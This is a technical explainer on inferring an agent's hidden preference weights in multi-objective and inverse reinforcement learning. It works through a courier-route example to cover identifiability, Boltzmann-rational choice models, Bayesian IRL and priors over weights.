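# Inferring an agent's hidden preference weights from interaction alone

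## Trade-offs as hidden weights

Most decisions involve conflicting goals. Someone planning a journey wants it to be quick, cheap, comfortable and reliable, while a dam operator wants to generate electricity, supply farms with water in summer and prevent floods. The weight given to each goal varies from person to person and from day to day, and people rarely state it as a number. Preference inference means estimating these weights from indirect evidence, such as people's choices or the circumstances surrounding them. The subject lies between two branches of machine learning. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error on several reward signals at once. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

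*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the journey and the dam to argue against the usual engineering practice of combining every objective into one hand-made reward, watching what the system does, and adjusting the reward. With this approach, engineers guess at a trade-off that the people affected should decide, and the system needs retraining when those people change their minds.

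### A courier and three routes

Suppose a courier can cross a city by three routes. Each stretch of road is one step and earns two scores, one for speed and one for safety. This pair is the step's reward vector, r. The return vector G is the sum of these vectors over the trip, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Route A is fast and dangerous and returns (10, 0). Route B returns (7, 6). Route C is slow and safe and returns (0, 10).

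All three routes lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A route worth (6, 5) would not be on the front, because B scores higher on both objectives. Finding the front rules out routes like that one, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining routes to choose.

Preference weights make that choice possible. They are non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to one. With two objectives, a single number w is enough, because a weight of w on speed leaves 1 − w on safety. Linear scalarization reduces a return vector to the weighted sum of its entries, so A is worth 10w to the courier, B is worth 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w, and C is worth 10(1 − w).

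| Weight on speed | A (10, 0) | B (7, 6) | C (0, 10) | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.0 | C |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | B |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 | A |

C and B tie at w = 4/11 (about 0.36), and B and A tie at w = 2/3. The courier takes C when w is below 4/11, B when it is between 4/11 and 2/3, and A when it is above 2/3. These choices differ only because of the weight, since the city stays the same. The weight is also meaningful only relative to the units of the scores. If safety were scored out of 5 instead of 10, a courier with w = 0.5 would need w = 1/3 to keep making the same choices.

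Linear weights are the usual assumption in this field, but they are known to miss some undominated options. A fourth route, D, with returns (4, 7), is an example. No other route dominates it, yet no value of w makes it the best, because D beats B only when w is below 0.25 and beats C only when w is above 0.43. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, list this as a limitation, along with the fact that linear weights cannot express a strict priority, such as putting safety before everything else. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, cites a 2023 result that linear weights can reach any point on the front.

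The two statements are compatible because the second relies on randomizing. A courier who takes B four days out of seven and C on the other three averages (4, 7.7), which dominates D, so D is not on the front of long-run averages. This average doesn't help someone who cares how each single trip turns out, a case that Hayes and colleagues treat separately. A dispatcher who sees the courier take D every morning has reason to doubt that a linear model fits the courier at any weight.

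### One policy for every weight

A policy is a rule that maps the agent's state to its next action. A preference-conditioned policy also takes the weights as input, so one trained network can represent the whole range of couriers. Training typically draws a new random weight vector for each episode and scores the agent by it. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies this approach to trucks that trade safety against time and energy.

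Such a policy makes inference worthwhile because fitting an agent to a person or a new situation then means finding a handful of weights, with no retraining. But the policy's behavior may not match the weights it is given. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained a standard conditioned policy on three games, ran it under 30 evenly spaced weight vectors, and checked whether the return on each objective rose with its weight. In Tetris it did, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.87, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. In Snake the correlation was 0.96 for the objective about death but −0.66 for another, so raising that objective's weight tended to lower its return. With a policy like that one, a dispatcher could infer the courier's weight exactly and still get the wrong route.

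### What the method is told

Papers on inferring preferences differ a good deal in what information the method may use. The phrase "from interaction alone" limits that information to what the interaction provides, which rules out more than one might expect.

| Information supplied | The courier's version | Interaction alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | "Speed counts 0.8 today" | No |
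| An event flag plus a rule | A "deadline moved" signal, and an instruction to set w to 0.8 when it fires | No |
| Answers to questions, or rankings | "I would rather take B than C" | No |
| A scalar reward that the hidden weights have already shaped | A score of 6.8 after route B | No |
| Behaviour and the state of the environment | The route taken, the traffic, the time left | Yes |

Giving an agent a flag that marks an event and a rule for responding to it comes close to giving it the weights, since the designer has already decided how each event should change them. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this sort as a benchmark for Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), in which an agent infers its own current weights without the flag or the rule. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in the paper's maze task the agent observes the time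 and energy remaining, so a shortened deadline shows up in the state. The agent still gets no label for the event and no instruction about how to respond.

Questions can be very informative, depending on their form. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of inferring the same weights for a simulated household robot with five objectives, and measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights that human experts had set. The similarity reached 0.935 after 25 comparisons between small groups of trajectories. Ordinary comparisons between two single trajectories reached only 0.358 after 50 answers and needed 500 to reach 0.897. A single demonstration, with no questions, scored 0.707, and the best of four ways of prompting ChatGPT with a written instruction scored 0.614. The weaker methods did worse than these figures suggest, because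 an even split across the five objectives would score at least 0.45 whatever weights the experts had set, and 0.63 where they had divided the weight equally between two objectives.

Some answers reveal nothing about the weights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the expert call two trajectories incomparable when neither dominates the other. Under that rule, every pair among A, B and C is incomparable. The answer shows where speed and safety conflict, but not how the courier trades one against the other. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) asks a teacher to compare behaviours under a weight vector that the method supplies. The unknown there is the reward vector, so the problem is different from inferring hidden weights.

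Scalar reward is an ordinary part of interaction in most reinforcement learning, but here it can reveal the hidden weights. If the dispatcher knows that B returns (7, 6) and sees a total score of 6.8, then 6 + w = 6.8, so one trip is enough to find that w = 0.8. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, use scalar reward in this way on a larger scale. They hold a conditioned policy fixed and search for the weights that produce the most scalar reward on a new task. In a navigation task with six nutrients, where the hidden preference cared about exactly one, 15 episodes were enough to put at least 0.75 of the weight on the right nutrient every time. The weights can still be hard to recover in a complicated game. In Super Mario, after 100 episodes, the largest weight was on the right objective in only three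 of five variants.

The remaining evidence is behaviour and the state of the environment. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled trajectories. Parts of the method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) do too. That paper tests its method on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

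A method that infers weights from interaction alone still starts with a good deal of information. It nearly always has the list of objectives, and it usually has the reward vector too. For the courier, this means it is told that speed and safety matter and how many points each street earns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues partly relax this by starting from a list of value names and learning both what each value means in a given domain and how much it counts. *LEMUR* (2026) learns the objectives themselves from the conflicting judgements of several teachers, but it needs answers to a great many questions. The hidden part is therefore typically small, with one number for the courier and four for a robot with five objectives.

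### Whose weights?

Two problems share this vocabulary, and they are easy to run together.

In one setting, an observer watches somebody else act and infers that person's weights. A dispatcher sees the courier take route B and concludes that the courier's weight, w, probably lies somewhere in the middle. This inference has a true answer because the courier had a weight before the dispatcher looked, and that weight helped cause the choice. Researchers can test such inferences on artificial agents whose weights they set themselves. Shah and colleagues did so on a six-by-six grid with two artificial travellers, one set to prefer grass and the other rocks. They drew ten trajectories from each, shuffled all twenty together without labels, and compared the weights their method recovered with the ones they had set.

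In the other problem, an agent infers its own working weights. A delivery robot in the courier's place might have a parcel due in ten minutes, a low battery and ice on the road. It has to settle on some w before it can choose a route. It can't infer w from its past choices, because that would only recover the weights it was already using. It can use only its situation and the return vectors it has been collecting.

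That evidence need not reflect a true weight. Cao and colleagues define an unobserved "true" preference vector, but it belongs to the agent's internal model, and in all their experiments the environment's state transitions do not depend on the weights. Such an agent therefore cannot be right or wrong about w in the way the dispatcher can be about the courier. We can still test whether the w it settled on led to good results, as measured by returns, completed tasks and recovery after conditions change. A method might do well on that test with weights that no person in the same position would endorse.

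### From evidence to belief

One observation is rarely enough to determine the weights, so most methods maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the values the weights could take. The prior is the belief before the evidence is considered. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a particular weight were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every candidate weight, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the posterior, which is the updated belief.

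Suppose the dispatcher considers only three values of w and thinks the courier is probably in a hurry, so she gives a 50 per cent chance to w = 0.8 and 25 per cent each to 0.5 and 0.2. She also thinks couriers take their best route nine times in ten and each of the other two one time in twenty. The courier takes B, which is the best route only if w is 0.5. She multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of choosing B given that value, which gives 0.225 for w = 0.5, 0.025 for 0.8 and 0.0125 for 0.2. After rescaling, she gives 86 per cent to w = 0.5 and a little under 10 per cent to 0.8, which she had previously thought most likely. Shah and colleagues make the same calculation when they estimate which kind of traveller produced each trajectory. The dispatcher made up the nine-in-ten figure, and most published methods replace it with Boltzmann-rational choice, a model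 in which better options are exponentially more likely.

The likelihood is hard to define when an agent infers its own weights, because there is no other person whose actions it could assign probabilities to. The designer must therefore stipulate what counts as evidence for a weight vector. Cao and colleagues treat a weight vector as better supported when it yields a larger weighted return on the agent's recent experience. Since the agent has no true weight to recover, we can judge this modelling decision only by the agent's later performance.

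## What behaviour can reveal about the weights

The dispatcher from the previous section knows the scores of all three routes. Suppose she also knows that the courier always takes the best route for a fixed weight w on speed. One morning she sees the courier take B, which scores (7, 6). B is the best route whenever w lies between 4/11 and 2/3 (about 0.36 to 0.67), so every weight in that range explains the choice equally well. Seeing the courier take B on another hundred mornings would not narrow the range.

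Each end of that range comes from comparing B with one of the other routes, and the same comparison works for any number of objectives. If an agent chooses the option with return vector G*, its weights satisfy w · (G* − G) ≥ 0 for the return vector G of every option it turned down, where the dot stands for a weighted sum. Each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a straight boundary. The remaining weights form an interval with two objectives and a polygon with three. An optimal choice therefore identifies a region of weights, and the dispatcher needs a further assumption to choose a single number from it.

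A different set of options can shrink the region of possible weights. If roadworks close B, the courier must choose between A and C, which tie at w = 0.5. If the courier takes A, w is at least 0.5. Combined with the earlier choice of B, this means w lies between 0.5 and 0.67.

The region can also be empty. Route D from the previous section, which returns (4, 7), is not the best at any weight, so no value of w explains why a courier would take it. D comes closest to being the best at w = 4/11, where it still falls 0.45 points short of both B and C. The courier may have made a mistake or may not weigh the objectives linearly, and one trip is too little evidence to tell which.

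### Weights that leave no trace

Weights depend on the units of the scores, so the region does too. For example, if the dispatcher halves every safety score, the same choice of B puts w between 2/9 and 1/2.

Other weights don't affect behaviour, whatever units are used. Suppose the dispatcher adds a third objective, ease of parking, and every route scores 5 on it. The courier's choice then depends only on the ratio between the weights on speed and safety, and the weight on parking could be almost anything. If fuel economy always rises and falls in exact proportion to speed, behaviour reveals the combined effect of their weights but not the weight on each. And if a new road is both the fastest and the safest, everyone takes it, however they weigh speed against safety. Objectives must conflict in some of the observed choices before anyone can infer a trade-off between them.

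### Why an inconsistent courier reveals more

A courier who sometimes takes an inferior route reveals more about w than one who never does, provided the lapses follow a known pattern. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, the logarithm of the odds between two routes equals the sharpness β times the difference in their worth. B is worth 6 − 9w more than A and 11w − 4 more than C. Suppose the courier takes B on 69 per cent of many mornings and splits the rest evenly between A and C. The log odds of B against either alternative are then about 1.5, so β(6 − 9w) and β(11w − 4) both equal 1.5. The only solution is w = 0.5 with β = 1. The dispatcher now has a single value for w instead of an interval, and also knows how consistent the courier is.

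The calculation works because A and C differ from B in two independent directions. In general, the odds determine the weights and β together when the differences between return vectors point in as many independent directions as there are objectives. Two objectives therefore require at least three routes, and five require at least six. The condition fails when parking is included as an objective, because no two routes differ on it.

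Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for comparisons between trajectories. A perfectly accurate judge reveals only the order of the returns. A judge with Boltzmann noise makes more errors when two returns are close, so the choices also reveal how far apart the returns are. They caution that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. In the dispatcher example, twenty mornings of observations would again narrow the weights only to a range.

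Having several objectives can introduce another ambiguity. Drago and colleagues let an expert call two trajectories incomparable. In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the utility differences across objectives and on how widely those differences spread. Swapping speed and safety throughout changes neither quantity, so the answers can't show which of the two learned utilities is which. With three or more objectives, the answers also can't reveal some ways of blending the utilities.

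### When the reward itself is unknown

The dispatcher has an unusual advantage because she knows how many points each street earns. Standard IRL has to infer a reward for every state, or for every action in every state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal, so they needed a rule for choosing among these rewards. They assumed the reward was a combination of known basis functions and picked the combination that separated the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives.

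Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much remains undetermined when an agent also values some randomness in its choices, as Boltzmann-like models assume. They show that the reward must have the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, λ sets how random the agent is, and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state, counting everything the agent expects from there on. Any choice of the value function v yields a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. In a city with 100 junctions and four possible turns at each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each junction sum to one, so 100 degrees of freedom remain. An observer can tell that the courier likes turning onto the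 bridge, but not whether the bridge is pleasant in itself or leads somewhere good.

Observing the agent under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can separate those two explanations if its reward stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that the reward is then unique up to an added constant. In practice the environments need to differ a good deal, because when they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

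*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the starting state is fixed and every action has a deterministic outcome, the behaviour of such a randomizing agent in a single environment reveals how much better one whole trajectory is than another. Recovering the reward for each step also requires the possible trajectories to be varied enough for an observer to solve for the individual rewards from their totals, as in a system of linear equations.

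Random transitions between states can remove even the trajectory-level information. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state is worth ten points more than the rest. The agent can't make reaching that state more likely, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states were worth the same.

### What known objectives add

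When the reward vector is known, an observer has to infer only a few weights instead of hundreds of unknown rewards. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this reduction by assuming that the reward was linear in known features and searching for the reward function that made the observed behaviour most probable. Lu (2023), in *Preference Inference from Demonstration in Multi-objective Multi-agent Decision Making*, likens the objectives in preference inference to the state features in inverse reinforcement learning.

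This does not remove every ambiguity in the theorems. Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping can't be detected from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for final states. Over a whole trip the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting point, so every route from that point gains or loses the same amount. If one of the listed objectives had this form, such as points for progress towards the destination, its weight would be hidden for the same reason as the parking objective's.

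Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the weights will be used. A dispatcher who only wants a robot to copy the courier in the same city can use any weight in the region, since all of them lead to B. But if B closes, a robot with w = 0.4 takes C and one with w = 0.65 takes A. This problem is much worse in general IRL. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. They prove that a reward that fits all the behaviour in one environment can take any expected value in another, for every action whose consequences have changed. Known objectives prevent this extreme, because the robot still knows that A is fast and C is safe.

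### Preferences or mistakes?

All of these results assume that the observer knows how an agent turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and every reward function is compatible with it because some planner would turn that reward function into the same policy.

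The courier who takes B might weigh speed and safety about equally, or might care only about safety but always pick the middle option out of habit. Watching the courier in more cities need not show which is true, since some planner can account for whatever the courier does there too. This is the main difference from the ambiguities above, which a second environment often resolves.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reliably reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann treat an explanation as a pair, a reward and a planner that turns it into behaviour, and measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find that trivial explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner just produces the observed behaviour. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they are seen doing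 at each moment, and the planner carries that out. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain hardly anything else. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives the same behaviour with a program of almost the same length, so the explanation that someone pursues safety skilfully is about as simple as the explanation that they pursue danger and always fail.

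An observer who makes no assumption about the planner cannot rule out a large loss. For any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the policy's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

The results about trivial and reversed explanations are proved, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that a sensible explanation is much longer than the trivial ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to the number and intricacy of human biases, and to evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. One can object that similar reasoning would undermine physics, where a simplicity rule has to divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and where trivial divisions also exist. If real preferences and biases produced the behaviour,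 the shortest program for the behaviour might compute it from them. This objection has some force against the trivial explanations but little against the reversed one, which is nearly as short as the original however the original came about.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest that a few of them, combined with enough data, might suffice. They cite as a promising start a method that begins with a noisily rational planner and then adapts it to fit a systematically biased agent.

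Methods for inferring preference weights build in several such assumptions. Non-negative weights exclude the reversed courier, who wants to be slow and unsafe, and a fixed list of objectives excludes a courier who values taking B for its own sake. Neither assumption excludes the courier who habitually chooses the middle route, and a dispatcher who assumes near-optimal choice will misread that courier with great confidence. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

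An agent's bias can even make its preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which an agent stands near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational agent moves away regardless of what the rewards are worth, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it prefers.

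### Methods that return a single answer

Several methods for multi-objective problems nevertheless return one weight vector. The older ones work by trial and error. Ikenaga and Arai's projection method of 2018 starts from a random guess, trains an agent with those weights, compares its average return vector with the demonstrator's, and tries again until the two agree. In 2022 Takayama and Arai replaced the undirected search with multiplicative weights. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe both and give the second method's update for objective n as

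wₙ ← wₙ × (1 + √(2 log k / N))^−(μₙ − μₙᴱ),

where k is the number of objectives, N is the number of rounds, μₙ is the agent's average return on the objective, and μₙᴱ is the demonstrator's. If the agent collects more of something than the demonstrator did, the weight on it falls.

Suppose the courier has taken B and the method starts from w = 0.8 with N = 100. The trained agent takes A and returns (10, 0), which is 3 points more speed and 6 points less safety than B. After one update and rescaling so that the weights sum to one, w is 0.60. The agent now takes B as well, so the difference is zero and the search stops. From a start of w = 0.2, the agent takes C and the first update moves w to 0.46, where the search also stops. Both answers reproduce the courier's behaviour perfectly, and they differ only because the starting guesses differed.

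Gradient fitting avoids training a new agent for every guess at the weights. Hwang and colleagues, whose household robot appeared in the previous section, keep a preference-conditioned policy fixed and adjust only the preference weights fed into it. They use gradient descent to find the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable under the policy, minimizing −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ; w). They repeat the search from several starting points and average the results. The search is fast because it fits at most five numbers.

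If the policy behaves as the linear theory predicts, the average of several points inside a region is also inside it, but its location still depends on the starting points. Hwang and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the least concentrated weights of their three kinds of evidence, and suggest this is because several similar weight vectors can produce the same trajectory. Human judges chose trajectories made from these weights in 55.6 per cent of comparisons for the scenario they were meant to suit, where arbitrary choices would give about 50 per cent. For the best version based on comparing groups of trajectories, the figure was 65 per cent.

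### Learning the map from behaviour to weights

In Dynamic Weight-based Preference Inference (DWPI), Lu and colleagues first train an agent that can behave according to any weights. They then draw many weight vectors, let the agent play an episode with each, and record the total reward on every objective. Next, they train a small neural network to predict the weights from these totals. To infer someone's weights, they average the rewards from that person's demonstrations and feed the result to the network. Inference takes less than a second, whereas the two older methods have to repeat their training for each new demonstrator.

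The main test used a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a grid game in which a submarine loses a point per step and can end the episode at any of ten treasures. Treasures that are farther away take longer to reach but are worth more. Each treasure is the best choice for a known interval of weights, and Lu and colleagues counted an inference as correct if it fell in the right interval. DWPI got all ten right. With optimal demonstrations, the projection method got eight right and multiplicative weights got nine. The table shows half of the results, and all its figures are for the weight on treasure.

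| Treasure | Correct interval | Midpoint | DWPI | Projection | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.155 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.34–0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.51–1.0 | 0.755 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The intervals vary greatly in width, so some correct answers are much closer to the true weight than others. For the fourth treasure, a correct answer locates the weight to within 0.01. For the tenth, the inferred weight is 0.75 for a demonstrator whose true weight is 0.52, and the test counts this as correct.

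DWPI's answers also sit close to the midpoints, as its training should make them. The network minimizes squared error, so its best prediction is the average of all the weights that lead to the same behaviour. If the training weights are spread evenly, that average is the middle of the interval. The spread of training weights therefore acts as an unstated prior, and the figure of 0.75 reflects it as well as what the demonstrator did. Training the network mostly on weights near 0.55 would have lowered the answer for the same behaviour.

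DWPI also scored 100 per cent when the demonstrator wasted one or two steps. Three quarters of its training data contained wasted steps, so this shows robustness to a kind of error the network was trained on. The projection method scored 90 per cent on the same test. Lu and colleagues report 80 per cent for multiplicative weights, but three of its ten answers lie outside their intervals, which makes the score 70 per cent.

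The results are harder to interpret in the other two environments, which have more objectives. One is a road-crossing task with five objectives. The other has six and involves gathering coloured items alongside a second agent that wants only the red ones. Lu and colleagues report that, with optimal demonstrations in the road task, DWPI reduced the mean squared error by 97.7 per cent relative to projection and 99.8 per cent relative to multiplicative weights. The second comparison is not very demanding, because their version of multiplicative weights put at least 98 per cent of the weight on the number of steps in 14 of 16 cases across both tasks. A likely cause is that each step carries a one-point penalty, and these penalties soon outweigh everything else in the exponent of the update.

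In the gathering task, DWPI barely distinguished three demonstrators who differed mainly in how much they valued red items. Their true weights for red items were 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11, but from optimal demonstrations DWPI inferred 0.07, 0.09 and 0.09, and its other estimates for the three were also nearly identical. The overall error figures do not show this problem. A regression gives this kind of result when different weights lead to similar returns, because it can do little better than predict the average of those weights.

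All the demonstrators were simulated agents of the same type that generated the training data. They had fixed linear weights and no human biases, so the experiments do not address the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Lu and colleagues leave real human demonstrations and non-linear preferences to future work. A person whose weights shift during the demonstration would pose a further problem, because averaging the rewards mixes the old weights with the new.

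More recent research tries to account for all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour instead of choosing one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) presents a general framework for this and an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for a subset of reward-learning problems. For the dispatcher, a robust choice could be one that limits the worst loss. Suppose she has only seen the courier take B, and B is now closed. If she sends a robot along A and the courier's true weight is 4/11, the trip is worth 2.7 points less than one along C. If she sends it along C and the true weight is 2/3, the loss is 3.3 points. A is the more cautious choice, and she can make it without settling on a value of w.

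## Choice models and priors: from behaviour to a belief about weights

The dispatcher's first guess, that couriers take their best route nine times in ten, makes a near miss as unlikely as a terrible choice. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, small sacrifices are common mistakes and large ones are rare. A courier with weights w takes route i, whose return vector is Gᵢ, with probability

P(i | w) = exp(β w · Gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β w · Gⱼ),

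where the sum covers every route on offer. Each extra point of worth multiplies the odds of a route by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 1.1 when β is 0.1. At β = 0 the courier chooses at random, and as β grows the courier comes closer to always taking the best route.

A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the scores. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural estimates of 4 to 16 for utilities that run from 0 to 1. The courier's routes are worth between 0 and 10 points, so the equivalent range is 0.4 to 1.6 per point. The estimates come from research on strategic games, so they are only a rough guide to couriers.

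Researchers often call β the rationality parameter, although Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as confidence in the demonstrator's optimality. The second description is safer because a low β can result from objectives missing from the model, even when the demonstrator is rational. For example, if a courier takes route B to pass a favourite bakery, a dispatcher whose list of objectives omits bakeries will need a lower β to fit that choice.

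### One choice of B

Suppose the dispatcher again considers three values of w and sees the courier take B once. The table gives the probability of that choice at each weight and the resulting posterior.

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B when β = 1 | 0.142 | 0.691 | 0.231 |
| Posterior from an even prior | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Posterior from a prior of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
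| Probability of B when β = 0.1 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.364 |
| Posterior from an even prior | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With β = 1, the choice of B strongly favours w = 0.5. It also favours 0.8 over 0.2, because a courier with w = 0.8 gives up only 1.2 points by taking B instead of A, while one with w = 0.2 gives up 1.8 by taking B instead of C. With β = 0.1, all three kinds of courier take B about a third of the time, so the dispatcher learns almost nothing from the choice.

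The prior can change the robot's choice of route even when the posteriors look similar. When β = 1, the middle weight gets about 65 per cent under either prior, but the average w is 0.53 under the even prior and 0.44 under the safety-leaning one. Because a route's worth is linear in w, the route with the highest expected worth is the one that is best at the average w. Route B is best at both averages, but if it closes, a robot with the even prior takes A and one with the safety-leaning prior takes C.

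### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies the same calculation to sequences of actions. It replaces a route's worth with Q*(s, a), the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An observer multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of all the observed actions by the prior probability of the reward function. This treats the actions as independent given the reward, which requires the demonstrator to follow one fixed policy and not explore.

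The posterior covers a space with one dimension per state, and its normalizing constant is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, avoids computing it by taking a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward at random. It moves there if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward's. The constant cancels in this ratio. The walk then visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

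At every step, the sampler must compute the optimal policy for the new reward. PolicyWalk saves work by updating the previous policy, but Chan and van der Schaar point out that in complicated environments one calculation can take hours, and sampling requires thousands. Inferring preference weights is easier because there are few unknowns. With five objectives and weights in increments of 0.05, there are 10,626 possible weight vectors, and a value function that takes the weights as input can score the demonstrations under each vector without retraining.

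Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated imperfect demonstrators. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, for an optimal and fully known policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. Its rule for choosing among equally good explanations therefore acts as a prior that favours rewards near zero.

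### What more choices settle

If the courier takes B five mornings running, the choice between the two priors in the table makes little difference. At β = 1, each trip multiplies the odds of w = 0.5 against w = 0.2 by about 4.9, and against w = 0.8 by about 3.0. After five trips, the dispatcher assigns w = 0.5 a probability above 99 per cent under either prior.

Within the range where B is best, however, trips by B do little to distinguish between candidate weights. Between 0.45 and 0.55, a trip by B favours 0.55 by only 1.03 to 1, so a dispatcher who initially thought 0.45 twice as probable would need 21 such trips to reach even odds. Lapses are much stronger evidence, since one trip by C favours 0.45 by 2.9 to 1. But 21 trips without a lapse would be very surprising at β = 1, and would suggest that β is higher.

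At β = 10 the courier rarely lapses. One trip by B nearly rules out 0.2 and 0.8, but a hundred trips by B shift the odds between 0.45 and 0.55 only from 2:1 to 1.99:1. Within the range, the dispatcher's belief therefore stays almost the same as her prior, however long she watches.

### Priors over weights

Weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a prior over them needs to respect both constraints, as the Dirichlet distribution does. It has one positive parameter aᵢ for each objective, and its density is proportional to the product of wᵢ^(aᵢ − 1) over all objectives. The average weight on an objective is that objective's parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

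When every parameter of the Dirichlet prior is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely. Even this flat prior makes very extreme weights unlikely. With five objectives, it gives a 31 per cent chance that one of them has a weight above 0.5, but less than a 1 per cent chance that one has a weight above 0.8. Setting every parameter to 10 expresses a belief that the weights are nearly equal, with each typically within about 0.06 of 0.2. Parameters well below 1 put most of the probability on weight vectors where a person cares about one objective and almost nothing else.

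A Dirichlet prior also makes every pair of weights negatively correlated. It therefore can't express the belief that couriers who value comfort tend to value reliability as well. A Gaussian passed through a softmax can. The method draws a score zᵢ for each objective from a Gaussian distribution and sets

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Correlated scores allow some weights to rise and fall together, with the remaining weights offsetting the change. A weight can be arbitrarily close to zero but never exactly zero.

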